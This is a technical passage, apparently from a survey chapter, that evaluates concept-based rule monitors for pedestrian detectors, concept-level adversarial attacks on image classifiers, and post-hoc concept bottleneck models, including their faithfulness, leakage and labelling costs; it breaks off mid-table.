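An AUC of 0.62 to 0.70 means that the alarm values contain some information about errors. Whether that information is useful depends on the alternatives, and the simplest alternative is a monitor that raises an alarm for every image. The published F-scores make this comparison possible. They combine precision $P$, the share of alarms that are right, with recall $R$, the share of faulty images that trigger an alarm:

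$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

F1 treats precision and recall equally, F10 depends almost entirely on recall unless precision is very low, and F0.1 depends mostly on precision. A monitor that always raises an alarm has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share $r$ of faulty images, so its $F_\beta$ score is $(1+\beta^2)\,r/(\beta^2 r+1)$.

For Mask R-CNN, the share of faulty images $r$ is 0.277. Schwalbe and colleagues give no separate share for EfficientDet, but its best F1 and F10 scores are what a monitor that always raises an alarm would get if about 60% of the images were faulty. The share for EfficientDet cannot be 27.7%, because its monitor reached a recall of 0.98 with a precision of 0.60. With 27.7% faulty images, this would require an AUC of at least 0.73, but the highest reported value is 0.70. EfficientDet received larger images, 640 × 640 pixels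 instead of 400 × 400, so the same relative error in a box fills a 33 × 33 window more easily, which probably explains part of the higher share.

The figures for the permanent alarm below were calculated from the published tables, and those for EfficientDet use the estimate of 60%. The ranges for the rule monitor cover Boolean, Łukasiewicz and product logic, with and without calibration.

| Score | Mask R-CNN, permanent alarm | Mask R-CNN, rule monitor | EfficientDet, permanent alarm | EfficientDet, rule monitor |
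|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, best threshold | 0.43 | 0.46–0.47 | 0.75 | 0.75–0.76 |
| F10, best threshold | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| F0.1, best threshold | 0.28 | 0.42–0.49 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| F1, threshold 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.14–0.30 | 0.75 | 0.41–0.59 |

By F1 and F10, the rule monitor is barely better than a permanent alarm, even with the thresholds that work best on the test images. At the default threshold of 0.5, it is clearly worse. Schwalbe and colleagues conclude that the rule recovers most of EfficientDet's errors, but distrusting every image would give about the same recall (0.98) and precision (0.60).

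The clear gain is in F0.1. At a high threshold, the EfficientDet monitor had a precision of at least 0.95 and a recall of at least 0.1. At those minimums, it would find about 60 of the 600 faulty images in a set of 1,000 and raise about three false alarms. A monitor like this is a good way to collect detector errors for retraining, but it can't be relied on for safety because it misses about nine in ten faulty images.

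The benefit of fuzzy logic, measured by F0.1, also depends on the detector. For Mask R-CNN, the score rose from 0.42 to between 0.47 and 0.49, but for EfficientDet it was 0.90 with or without fuzzy logic. The substantial improvement that Schwalbe and colleagues report when precision matters most therefore holds only for Mask R-CNN. At the untuned threshold of 0.5, fuzzy logic helped both detectors. Łukasiewicz logic did best there, perhaps because it adds up weak scores from several body parts.

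A monitor trained to predict failures can do much better. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained one on examples of the detector YOLOv8 missing people. It reached an AUC of 0.93 on COCO's 2,693 validation images with people. The two results are not directly comparable, because the detector was different and an image counted as faulty if any person in it lacked a matching box. Their monitor needs more than 57,000 training images with labelled people, and a second large network has to process every image. Methods that only detect unusual activations had an AUC of 0.53 to 0.54 in the same test.

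Schwalbe and colleagues also tried the reverse rule, "A person should have a body part", to find boxes where there is no person. A box counted as wrong if its person score was above 0.5 and true person boxes covered less than 20% of it. Only 1.60% of Mask R-CNN's boxes and 0.03% of EfficientDet's were wrong. The F10 scores were 0.84 to 0.85 for Mask R-CNN and 0.45 to 0.48 for EfficientDet, while a permanent alarm would get 0.62 and 0.03. This rule beats the permanent alarm more clearly than the first one does. Part of its success may follow from the definitions, because a box with a low person score can neither count as wrong nor get a high alarm value. The tiny share of wrong boxes suggests that the test included many such boxes.

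### What a broken rule can mean

Schwalbe and colleagues looked through the images with the lowest consistency scores, leaving out pixels with negligible alarm values. Mask R-CNN often drew boxes too small around people whose visible parts were separated by an object or by their own limbs. It also seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden, for example by the camera angle or the edge of the picture. These findings suggest remedies such as adding training images in which objects partly cover people. A mediocre AUC is acceptable for this kind of manual review, since a false alarm takes up only a few seconds of someone's time.

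An alarm can occur even when the detector is correct. The concept model may have labeled a branch as an arm, or a coarse arm mask may spill over the edge of a correct person box. The rule can also be wrong. For example, a rule that every eye belongs to a person fails on a dog's eye. An engineer has to look at the concept mask and the photograph to tell these cases apart. A system that has to react while driving cannot wait for this inspection, so it needs an estimate of how often each kind of alarm is justified.

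Schwalbe and colleagues warn that rules containing assumptions about anatomy could lead to unfair safety guarantees. For instance, the rule "A person should have a body part" will fail more often for people in long robes or people without some of their limbs. If the car lowers its confidence in a box whenever the rule fails, it protects these people less well.

The absence of an alarm is not strong evidence either. The concept models use the same activations as the detector, so fog that makes the detector miss a pedestrian may make the concept models miss the pedestrian too. All scores are then low and the rule holds. The best concept for a monitor may therefore be one that the detector hardly uses, provided that its scores are aligned with the concept. If the person boxes depended mainly on arms, the detector would nearly always produce a box when the arm model finds an arm, and the arm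 model would also fail in most cases where the detector misses a person.

### Searching for images that break a rule

Instead of waiting for a camera to record a broken rule, one can try to construct one. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, proposed this as an extension of adversarial attacks, which change the pixels of an image very slightly so that a network gives a wrong answer. Their target is a concept-based property, a rule that involves concepts missing from the network's own outputs, such as

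$$\text{red} \land \text{octagonal} \rightarrow \text{stop sign}$$

where $\land$ means "and". The fuzzy value of the rule changes smoothly with the pixels almost everywhere, so the usual attack methods can push it towards 0 by following its gradient.

An image breaks this rule if it scores as red and octagonal but not as a stop sign. An ordinary attack succeeds whenever the image no longer scores as a stop sign, even if the attack achieved this by lowering the score for red. The outputs that break the rule are therefore a subset of those that satisfy an ordinary attack. Dankworth and Schwalbe count the smaller search space as an advantage, though fewer solutions can also be harder to find. Other rules cover failures that would not count as successes for an ordinary attack. For example, an image breaks "not octagonal implies not a stop sign" if the network still recognises the stop sign but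 the octagon score has dropped.

A broken rule is still ambiguous, because the attack may have fooled only the concept model. Dankworth and Schwalbe expect concepts to be easier to attack than the logic connecting them to the output.

The first paper titled *Attack logics, not outputs* presented the idea without experiments. A year later, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) tested it in a longer paper with the same title, using handwritten digits, German traffic signs and five networks. They trained the concept models for traffic signs on 7,227 synthetic images that combined shapes, colours and symbols freely, including blue, diamond-shaped stop signs. In real photographs, octagons and the word "STOP" always appear together, so a model trained on photographs could not have learned to tell the two concepts apart.

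One test used images of traffic signs with a small square whose colour indicated the class, so the networks could learn the square's colour instead of the sign. Dankworth and colleagues retrained each network on equal numbers of unaltered and attacked images. As a control, they also retrained on images altered to satisfy the rules better. The table gives F1 scores on the original test images.

| Network | No retraining | Ordinary attack | Rule-breaking attack | Control |
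|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.964 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.862 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.925 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from retraining on altered images of any kind. Retraining on the rule-breaking attack added at most 0.02 over retraining on the ordinary one. The difference was largest for ResNet-8, but the standard deviation between runs there was 0.04 to 0.05. The vision transformer's gain of 0.013 is more convincing, with standard deviations below 0.01. However, that network became less resistant to ordinary attacks, scoring 0.68 on attacked images compared with 0.89 after retraining on the ordinary attack.

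A network can break some of the rules without being at fault. The concept models for shapes and colours were almost perfect, but those for symbols had average F1 scores between 0.22 in the vision transformer and 0.65 in VGG-16. Errors in the symbol models can therefore easily break a rule that defines a stop sign by its shape, colour and symbol. Another rule defines a "no entry" sign as any circular white sign with a red border. A 30 km/h sign also fits that description, so a network that classifies it correctly breaks the rule.

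Dankworth and colleagues did not use the share of satisfied rules as their main measure, because a rule holds automatically whenever its "if" part is false. A network that never detects an octagon satisfies every rule that starts with "octagonal". In the test with coloured squares, a network could therefore satisfy a large share of the rules while relying on the squares.

Retraining also changes the activations that the concept models depend on. After VGG-16 was retrained with rule-breaking images, the symbol models' average F1 score on ordinary traffic signs fell from 0.65 to 0.02. An engineer who repaired the pedestrian detector this way would have to retrain and retest every concept model.

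## Letting the prediction run through concept scores

A rule monitor uses concept scores to check a prediction, but they can also be used to make it. A post-hoc concept bottleneck replaces the frozen network's final classifier with a small new one that takes only concept scores as input.

Suppose the new classifier computes its "person" score as 2 × arm + 1.5 × eye − wheel. A photograph with an arm score of 0.9, an eye score of 0.2 and a wheel score of 0.1 gets a person score of 2.0. If someone notices that the "arm" is a branch and sets the arm score to 0, the person score falls to 0.2. A bottleneck allows this correction by editing one score, whereas Koh and colleagues noted that it is unclear how to edit an ordinary network's activations so that only one concept changes.

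This design guarantees that the new classifier uses the concept scores, but the old one may have relied on something else entirely. The weight of 2 also explains a decision only if the arm score tracks arms, and most problems with these models come from scores that don't track their concepts.

### The original version

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a linear SVM for each concept on 50 pairs of images with and without the concept. These images could come from a different dataset than the one used for the task. The score for concept $i$ is $s_i = a \cdot v_i / \|v_i\|^2$, where $a$ is the activation vector and $v_i$ is the concept vector. A new linear classifier predicts the class from these scores, with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to zero so that each class depends on fewer concepts.

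They also tried adding a residual, a second linear classifier $r$ that receives all the activations. They froze the concept classifier $g$ and then trained $r$ to correct its errors. The output became $g(s) + r(a)$.

| Task | Measure | Original network | Concepts only | With residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | accuracy | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | accuracy | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
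| COCO-Stuff (objects in scenes) | mean average precision | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| CUB (200 bird species) | accuracy | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | AUC | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | AUC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the concept-only results comparable to the original model's in every task except CIFAR-100. That is generous, given the loss of 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.085 on ISIC. The HAM10000 result is more impressive because the bottleneck used only eight medical concepts, and its weights were consistent with dermatological knowledge, with a blue-whitish veil, for example, counting towards malignancy.

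The residual recovers most of the lost accuracy by letting any information in the activations bypass the concept bottleneck, so the concept weights describe only part of the decision. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats such bypasses as a direct route for task information.

### Editing a class by its concepts

Editing the weights is a simple way to change the classifier's behaviour for all images at once. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained bottlenecks on photographs in which, for instance, every table came with a dog, then tested them on tables without dogs. Across ten such cases, zeroing the unwanted weight, such as the one from "dog" to "table", raised average accuracy from 0.656 to 0.686. Scaling up the class's remaining weights to compensate raised it to 0.750. Retraining on images from the test situation gave 0.859, but the edit needs no images.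 With the residual, the same edit reached only 0.713, since the residual could still pass information about the dog to the classifier.

In a second experiment, 30 machine-learning practitioners saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for a class and deleted those that made no sense. They took about 34 seconds per case and did not know what was wrong with the training images. Accuracy rose from 0.620 to 0.719, while deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 0.604. The practitioners must therefore have learned something true about the scores from the concept names. But these figures cover only the class with the misleading training images, so they do not show whether accuracy fell on other classes.

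### Concept labels without annotators

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested a version that doesn't need labelled concept images. It uses CLIP, a vision-language model that maps images and texts into one space where matching pairs lie close together, so the vector for the word "stripes" can serve as a concept vector. On CIFAR-100 this raised accuracy from 0.520 to 0.600, though the number of concepts in the bottleneck also rose from 170 to 527. The method requires CLIP as the frozen network.

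In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues removed that restriction. They asked the language model GPT-3 for the important features of each class, the things usually seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. They then deleted long phrases, near-synonyms and concepts too similar to a class name. CLIP scored every training image against each remaining concept, and a linear layer on the frozen network learned to reproduce the pattern of those scores. The team dropped the concepts that the layer reproduced badly and trained a classifier on the rest, with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

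Oikarinen and colleagues built the first concept bottleneck for the full ImageNet task. It had 4,505 concepts and an accuracy of 72.0%, compared with 76.1% for the original network. On the bird task, they report 74.3%, compared with about 60% for the 2022 method. But their original network reached 76.7%, while the 2022 paper's reached 61.2%. Both bottlenecks lost about 2.4 points, so the difference comes from the starting networks.

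CLIP's scores apply to whole images and are often wrong. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) replaces CLIP with Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around whatever a text describes. A concept counts as present if the detector finds it with a confidence above 0.15. The boxes also provide cropped training images that show the concept alone. For each image, the detector looks only for the concepts that the language model listed for that image's class. If "orange bill" is not on a species' list, no photograph of that species can get the label. This matters for alignment because the labels depend partly on the class, so a concept model can do well on them by recognising the species.

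*Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) describes later versions that add hierarchies of classes or predict where a concept lies. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* still uses the label-free version as a baseline and calls CLIP's labels noisy and, in practice, often incomplete.

### Why meaningless concepts can give high accuracy

All these papers judge a bottleneck largely by its accuracy on the task. But accuracy can be high even when the concept scores mean nothing. Take again the two-filter layer in which the torso filter $z_1$ is the person score and $z_2$ detects arms. Now invent two "concepts" with arbitrary weights and call them "trumpet" and "Tuesday":

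$$c_1 = z_1 + 2z_2, \qquad c_2 = 3z_1 - z_2$$

Since $c_1 + 2c_2 = 7z_1$, a new classifier can compute $(c_1 + 2c_2)/7$ and reproduce the old person score exactly. Its explanation would attribute that score to "trumpet" with weight 1/7 and "Tuesday" with weight 2/7, neither of which describes a person.

The general argument has the same form. Suppose a layer has $d$ activations, but they vary along only $m$ directions, so that $a = Uz$ for some $z$ with $m$ entries. Draw $K$ random concept vectors and write them as the rows of a matrix $P$. The scores are then $c = Pa = PUz$. If $K \ge m$, the matrix $PU$ almost certainly loses no information, and its pseudoinverse $(PU)^{\dagger}$ recovers $z$ from the scores. If the original network computed its class scores as $W a$, the new classifier can compute them as

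$$W\,U\,(PU)^{\dagger}\,c$$

This is a linear function of the scores, so a linear classifier can represent it. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) derive this result and extend it to activations that lie on a curved surface. In that case, the number of random scores needed grows in proportion to the surface's dimension but only logarithmically with $d$. However, undoing the projection may require a non-linear classifier.

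Srivastava and colleagues had already proved a bound for fewer vectors than activations. If $K$ is the number of vectors, $d$ the number of activations, $w$ the weights of the classifier to be imitated, and $\lambda$ the largest variance of the activations in any direction, then the expected squared error is at most $\lambda\,(1 - K/d)\,\|w\|^2$, and 0 once $K \ge d$. The ImageNet bottleneck used 4,505 concepts on a ResNet-50 with 2,048 activations, so without the limit on non-zero weights, 4,505 random vectors would have lost no accuracy.

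The theory explains why random concept directions classify almost as well as learned ones. On CIFAR-100, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues found that as they added random vectors, accuracy approached that of the original network and the error in reconstructing the activations fell. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) used terms from Roman law and strings such as "hboxpfschan" as concepts and still got more than 85% accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

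Irrelevant concepts can give high accuracy partly because of linearity, as Tapli and colleagues argue, since two linear layers in a row amount to one. The number of concepts also matters. Ten aligned concepts followed by a linear classifier amount to one linear layer too, but one restricted to ten directions. That restriction disappears when there are too many concepts, and Tapli and colleagues used 2,500 random strings on 2,048 activations. Their remedy, a non-linear layer before the concept scores, lowered accuracy with irrelevant concepts by about 25 points, to roughly 60%, which is still far above the 1% expected from guessing.

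Srivastava and colleagues instead limit how many concepts each class may use. The table gives accuracy with an average of five non-zero weights per class.

| Task | Random vectors | Label-free (CLIP) | Grounding DINO labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50) | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| CUB (ResNet-18) | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

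In the first three tasks, limiting the number of weights separates real concepts from random ones. On the bird task, random vectors beat the label-free concepts by 15 points and came within eight points of the original network. That network had been trained on the same species, and its activations probably separate them so clearly that five well-chosen random sums are nearly enough to tell them apart. The limit is a useful control, but a good accuracy still has to be compared with the random result for the same task.

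### Testing the scores with the correct rule

Measuring alignment directly requires a task where the true concepts and their relation to the classes are known. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues used Elements, a set of synthetic images of coloured, textured shapes from Nicolson and colleagues. A small CNN first learned to recognise objects in images containing several objects. The bottleneck then had to classify images of a single object into 36 combinations, such as "red striped square".

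They compared two final classifiers. One learned its weights from the concept scores, as usual. The other applied the correct rule, by which red, striped and square together mean "red striped square". Only the learned classifier can compensate for wrong scores. The first four rows of the table use correct concept labels from different kinds of image, and the rest use single-object images with imperfect labels. The cosine measures how similar each concept vector is to a reference vector trained on correct labels from the task.

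| Concept training data | Concept accuracy on the task | Cosine to reference | Learned classifier | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task images | 100% | 0.96 | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 0.97 | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with it | 89% | 0.57 | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns | 77% | 0.47 | 100% | 21% |
| 25% of labels flipped at random | 98% | 0.02 | 100% | 98% |
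| CLIP labels | 56% | 0.05 | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 labels | 58% | 0.05 | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO labels | 85% | 0.02 | 100% | 4% |

The learned classifier was nearly perfect in every case, so its accuracy can't be used to judge the concepts. With the correct rule in place of the learned classifier, accuracy was 21% for concepts learned from abstract patterns and 4% for those learned from Grounding DINO's labels, barely above the 2.8% expected from guessing.

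Concept accuracy does not predict these results well. Every image has one shape, one colour and one texture, so most concepts are absent from it. If there were ten concepts, a model that always answered "absent" would be right 70% of the time. An accuracy of 85% would then mean an average of 1.5 errors per image, and a single error can make the class wrong. The second row shows the opposite case, with 70% concept accuracy and 99% class accuracy. This can happen if the rule compares scores instead of applying thresholds, and if all scores are too low in single-object images but the right colour still gets the highest colour score.

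The correct rule may therefore also penalise scores that are merely on the wrong scale. A fairer test would fit one scale and one offset for each concept on a few labelled images before applying the rule. If the 21% then rose sharply, the vectors would be better than the original figure suggests.

### Concepts learned from different images

The abstract patterns fail because of covariate shift. The concept means the same in both sets of images, but the images differ, and so do their activations. A "striped" model trained on wallpaper may learn a boundary that doesn't work for striped squares. The 2022 method carries this risk whenever the concept images come from another collection.

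To estimate the danger without concept labels from the task, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues train a discriminator, a linear classifier that tries to tell the activations of the two collections apart. From its error rate $\epsilon$ they compute a divergence $\hat d \approx 2(1-2\epsilon)$, which is 0 if the discriminator can only guess and 2 if it is never wrong. A theorem from the theory of domain adaptation then limits the concept model's error on the task:

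$$\text{error}_{\text{task}} \le \text{error}_{\text{training images}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat d + \Omega + \lambda$$

Here $\Omega$ allows for the limited number of samples, and $\lambda$ is the smallest combined error that a single concept model could have on both collections. They treat $\lambda$ as negligible because the concept's meaning does not change.

The bound is a weak guarantee. If the discriminator errs on 10% of the images, $\hat d$ is 1.6 and the bound allows an extra error of 0.8, although no error rate can exceed 1. The measure is more useful for ranking collections. Its correlation with the actual loss of accuracy was above 0.9 over the pairs of image sets in Elements, and above 0.85 with bird photographs and the Broden collection.

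Part of this agreement may come from how they built the bird test. For each concept, they took the positive examples from one collection and the negative examples from the other. A "beak" model could then succeed in training by distinguishing Broden photographs from bird-task photographs, and it would detect no beaks on the task. This effect would be stronger when the collections are easier to tell apart, so the divergence and the loss of accuracy would rise together even if beaks looked identical in both. The two collections also give only four pairings, two of which match a collection with itself. A better test would take both positives and negatives from the same collection.

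### Random and systematic label errors

Flipping a quarter of the labels at random did almost no harm because the correct label was still the more common one. Among images with the concept, 75% still have the label "present", and among those without it, 25% do. A concept model trained on enough images learns these averages and outputs about 0.75 or 0.25. The gap between these scores is half what it would be without the noise, but a threshold of 0.5 still gives the right answer.

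Systematic errors do not average out. If a vision-language model answers "boat" whenever it sees water, the concept model learns to detect water, and more images only make it more certain. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues express this as a condition on the label errors. With $\tilde c$ for the label, $c^*$ for the truth and $a_j$ for an activation, training on the wrong labels leads to the right concept model if

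$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c - c^*)\,a_j\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every } j$$

This holds if the labels are correct or if their errors are unrelated to the activations. Random flips do not strictly satisfy this condition. A flip changes "present" to "absent" or the reverse, so the average error is −0.25 where the concept is present and +0.25 where it is absent. If the concept is present in half the images, the errors have a correlation of −0.5 with any activation that tracks it perfectly. The measured correlations for random flips were still close to zero, perhaps because no single activation tracks a concept well. The noisy labels did little harm because they preserved the boundary, which the condition does not require.

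The Elements results also cast doubt on two of the study's own measures. The model with noisy labels and the model with Grounding DINO's labels both had vectors with a cosine of only 0.02 to the reference, yet the first detected concepts with 98% accuracy and the second failed. A low cosine is harmless if the vectors differ only in directions along which the activations never vary. For example, if the third filter always outputs 0, the weights (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 50) produce identical scores, but their cosine is 0.02. The label-free method starts from random weights, and training would leave the irrelevant parts of them unchanged. Comparing the scores on task images avoids this problem.

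The second measure is the average correlation between label errors and activations, which Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues propose for ranking sources of labels. It was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, which makes Grounding DINO the preferred source by this criterion. Under the correct rule, the order was reversed, with Grounding DINO at 4%, CLIP at 54% and DINOv3 at 78%. The three correlations are very close, and an average over concepts is a weak indicator of performance on a task in which every concept has to be right. Computing the measure also requires the true labels, and anyone who has those can check the concept scores directly.

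### Beyond coloured shapes

The mathematical argument about random vectors, supported by experiments on photographs, gives good reason to distrust task accuracy in general. The 4% figure is harder to generalize from. Grounding DINO learned from natural photographs, which look very different from geometric shapes on a white background, and Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues observed that it often failed to find the shapes.

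*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared such labels with reference annotations for three image collections. Grounding DINO had a precision of 0.18 and a recall of 0.64 on synthetic 3D shapes, 0.56 and 0.54 on celebrity portraits, and 0.97 and 0.90 on bird photographs. Srivastava and colleagues measured a lower precision of 0.72 on birds, with a recall of 0.97. CLIP did worse on birds, with a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.58. The quality of machine-made labels depends heavily on the images, and Elements is close to the worst case.

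The results on their 3D shapes also confirm the main finding. CLIP's labels for these images had a precision of 0.32 and a recall of 0.30, yet a label-free bottleneck trained on them recognised the target object with an F1 score of 0.96. On real photographs, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues found that the label errors for birds correlated significantly with the network's activations for all three sources. They did not report results with a correct rule for birds, so the study does not show how much those errors matter.

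### Information leakage

A bottleneck can give a misleading explanation even when every concept model is correct. Suppose two bird species both have yellow bellies, but the "yellow belly" score is about 0.95 for one and 0.7 for the other. Both scores are correct at a threshold of 0.5. A classifier can still separate the species with a threshold of 0.8, but its explanation, "yellow belly", would be false because the bellies do not differ.

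This is information leakage, which occurs when a score carries more information about the class than the true concept value does. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates it with a handwritten-digit task in which knowing the true concept doesn't help predict the class, so any success must come from leakage. Replacing the scores with yes-or-no answers removes the difference between 0.95 and 0.7. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats this as an ad hoc fix. The fix is also incomplete, because a large set of arbitrary yes-or-no answers can still identify a class.

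Leakage and alignment are separate problems. In the Elements experiment, one leakage measure gave 0.56 for the perfect concept models trained on task images and 0.41 for those trained on abstract patterns. The learned classifier used extra information in both cases, but the models trained on abstract patterns had worse concepts despite leaking less. When the correct rule replaces the learned classifier, leakage is zero by definition, even if the concepts are wrong.

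Leakage measures need careful interpretation. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the stability of their measure depended on the classifier used to estimate it, and they validated it mainly on synthetic data. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one type of model had almost no leakage because it predicted the class from the image rather than from its concepts.

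Before relying on a converted network, an engineer should label the concepts in a few hundred images from the actual task and check each concept score against those labels. The engineer should then train the same final classifier on an equal number of random vectors for comparison, with the same limit on non-zero weights. If experts can write down how the concepts determine the class, applying their rule to the scores is the test that is hardest to pass by accident. If no such rule exists, the engineer can train the final classifier on the true concept labels and then give it the predicted scores. Because the classifier is not trained on those scores, it cannot learn to use their errors.

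## Labels, running costs and human readers

Testing a converted network takes a few hundred labelled images beyond those used to train the concept models. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) lists the cost and availability of these labels among the field's well-known problems.

The amount of labelling depends on the concept. Ten masks per concept have been enough for some whole objects, while Schwalbe used about 19,000 COCO photographs to train body-part models for the detector SSD. At one minute per mask, labelling 19,000 photographs would take about two months of full-time work. But 19,000 is not a minimum, since COCO already included keypoints and Schwalbe had little reason to use fewer photographs.

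Labels also take little work to produce when a concept, unlike an arm, has a predictable position. Schwalbe labelled the digits on German traffic signs with one rule per type of sign. Once a 30 km/h sign is cropped and scaled to 48 × 48 pixels, the "3" always lies in a 12 × 18 pixel box whose upper left corner is at (16, 14).

For a rule monitor, the rule determines which concepts need labels. For explanations, the choice of concepts often depends on which labelled datasets already exist, and a network may rely on something that nobody has labelled. Lee and colleagues point out that research has mostly used static properties, such as objects and colours. Movement could help distinguish a real pedestrian from one pictured on the side of a truck, but still photographs can't provide labels for it.

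### One network, two labelled collections

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much an explanation depends on the labelled images. They explained a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, once using ADE20k (19,733 images) and once using Pascal (10,103 images), both of which are parts of Broden.

Their simplest method fits a linear model that predicts the network's answer from the true concept labels. With ADE20k labels, the most important concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal labels, they were plaything and road. For "corn field", "dog" was important with Pascal but not with ADE20k. The method does not use the network's activations, so it only shows which concepts accompany an answer in a particular dataset.

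Methods that do use the activations also gave different results with the two collections. Ramaswamy and colleagues named 123 single units of the network after the concepts they responded to most, and 60 of them got very different names. One was "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. They also trained TCAV vectors for 32 concepts on each collection. These detected their concepts well, with a mean AUC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal, but the mean cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was only about 0.08.

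That figure probably exaggerates the disagreement, since classifier vectors for the same concept can differ a lot even within one collection. Comparing vectors from two halves of ADE20k would show how much of the difference is due to unstable training. One could also apply the ADE20k "dog" model to Pascal. If it still found the dogs, the low cosine similarity would matter for interpreting the vector but not for using its score.

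Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the collections' contents are responsible. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but 0.5% of the ADE20k images. Later work has examined this kind of cause more directly. In 2025, Schwalbe and colleagues varied the background while keeping the object fixed, and the 2026 study of post-hoc bottlenecks measured how easily a classifier can tell two collections apart.

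Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend concept images that resemble the network's training data, which makes sense for explaining what the network learned. For an arm output that will run in a car, similarity to the car's camera images is more important.

### Concepts that are harder to detect than the class

The same study found that many concepts are harder to detect than the classes they are supposed to explain. It measured this by average precision, which reflects how well a model ranks images with the concept above the others, adjusted for how common each concept is. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. The class "bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five main concepts in its explanation ranged from 9.6% for "screen door" to 39.9% for "toilet". Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class.

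This requirement is too strict, because a network can combine several weak cues into a strong one. If five independent cues are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time. The comparison was also uneven, because the scene scores came from a network trained on those scenes, while the concept scores came from linear models attached to a frozen network. Still, a concept model that performs badly is a poor basis for an explanation, regardless of how the network works.

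### Computing costs

Trained concept models take very little computation to run. On a layer with 256 filters, a 1 × 1 concept model has 256 weights and one constant. If the layer has 100 × 100 positions for an image of 400 × 400 pixels, the model needs 256 × 10,000 = 2.56 million multiplications per image. Enlarging the mask takes about four more per image pixel, or 0.64 million. Models for five body parts therefore have 1,285 parameters and need about 16 million multiplications per image.

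For comparison, an ordinary convolutional layer of a detector, with 3 × 3 filters and 256 filters in both its input and its output, has 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 weights, not counting constants. On the same grid, it needs 5.9 billion multiplications. All five concept models together need less than 0.3% as many, and a detector has many layers. The concept models need so few because the detector has already computed the activations they use.

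Training can take more resources, mainly storage. One activation map of this size contains 2.56 million numbers, or about 10 megabytes at four bytes each. Storing the maps for 19,000 photographs would take about 195 gigabytes per layer. A later layer with 25 × 25 positions and the same number of filters would need a sixteenth of that. An engineer comparing several early layers may prefer to run the detector again in each pass instead of storing the maps.

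### What happens when the detector changes

A concept model's weights fit the filters of one particular trained network. For example, the arm model with weights (1.5, −1, 0.5) and constant −2 gives the activation pixel (2, 0, 1) a score of 0.82. If the developers retrain the detector from scratch, it may learn the same three filters with the first two swapped. The same arm then produces (0, 2, 1) and scores only 0.03, so the arm output is useless even though the detector is as good as before.

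Fine-tuning usually changes a network less, but Schwalbe notes that developers can hardly control how it affects the network's behaviour on unrelated images, so each round of retraining calls for a full verification of the detector. The concept models also need to be verified again. The labelled photographs remain valid, but the engineer has to compute new activation maps and test the old concept models on held-out images. If the results have dropped, the concept models need retraining, and the best layer may have changed. The alarm thresholds and calibration also need checking. Even without retraining, rounding the detector's weights to fit a smaller chip changes the activations and is a reason to repeat the tests.

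### How many concepts people can handle

Ramaswamy and colleagues also studied how people use concept-based explanations. They recruited 125 participants through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Each participant saw ten photographs and had to work out which of four scenes the network had predicted for each one. Three groups got explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. These participants ticked the concepts they could see in the photograph and saw the resulting score for each scene. A fourth group instead saw ten example images for each scene.

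| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Correct scene | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
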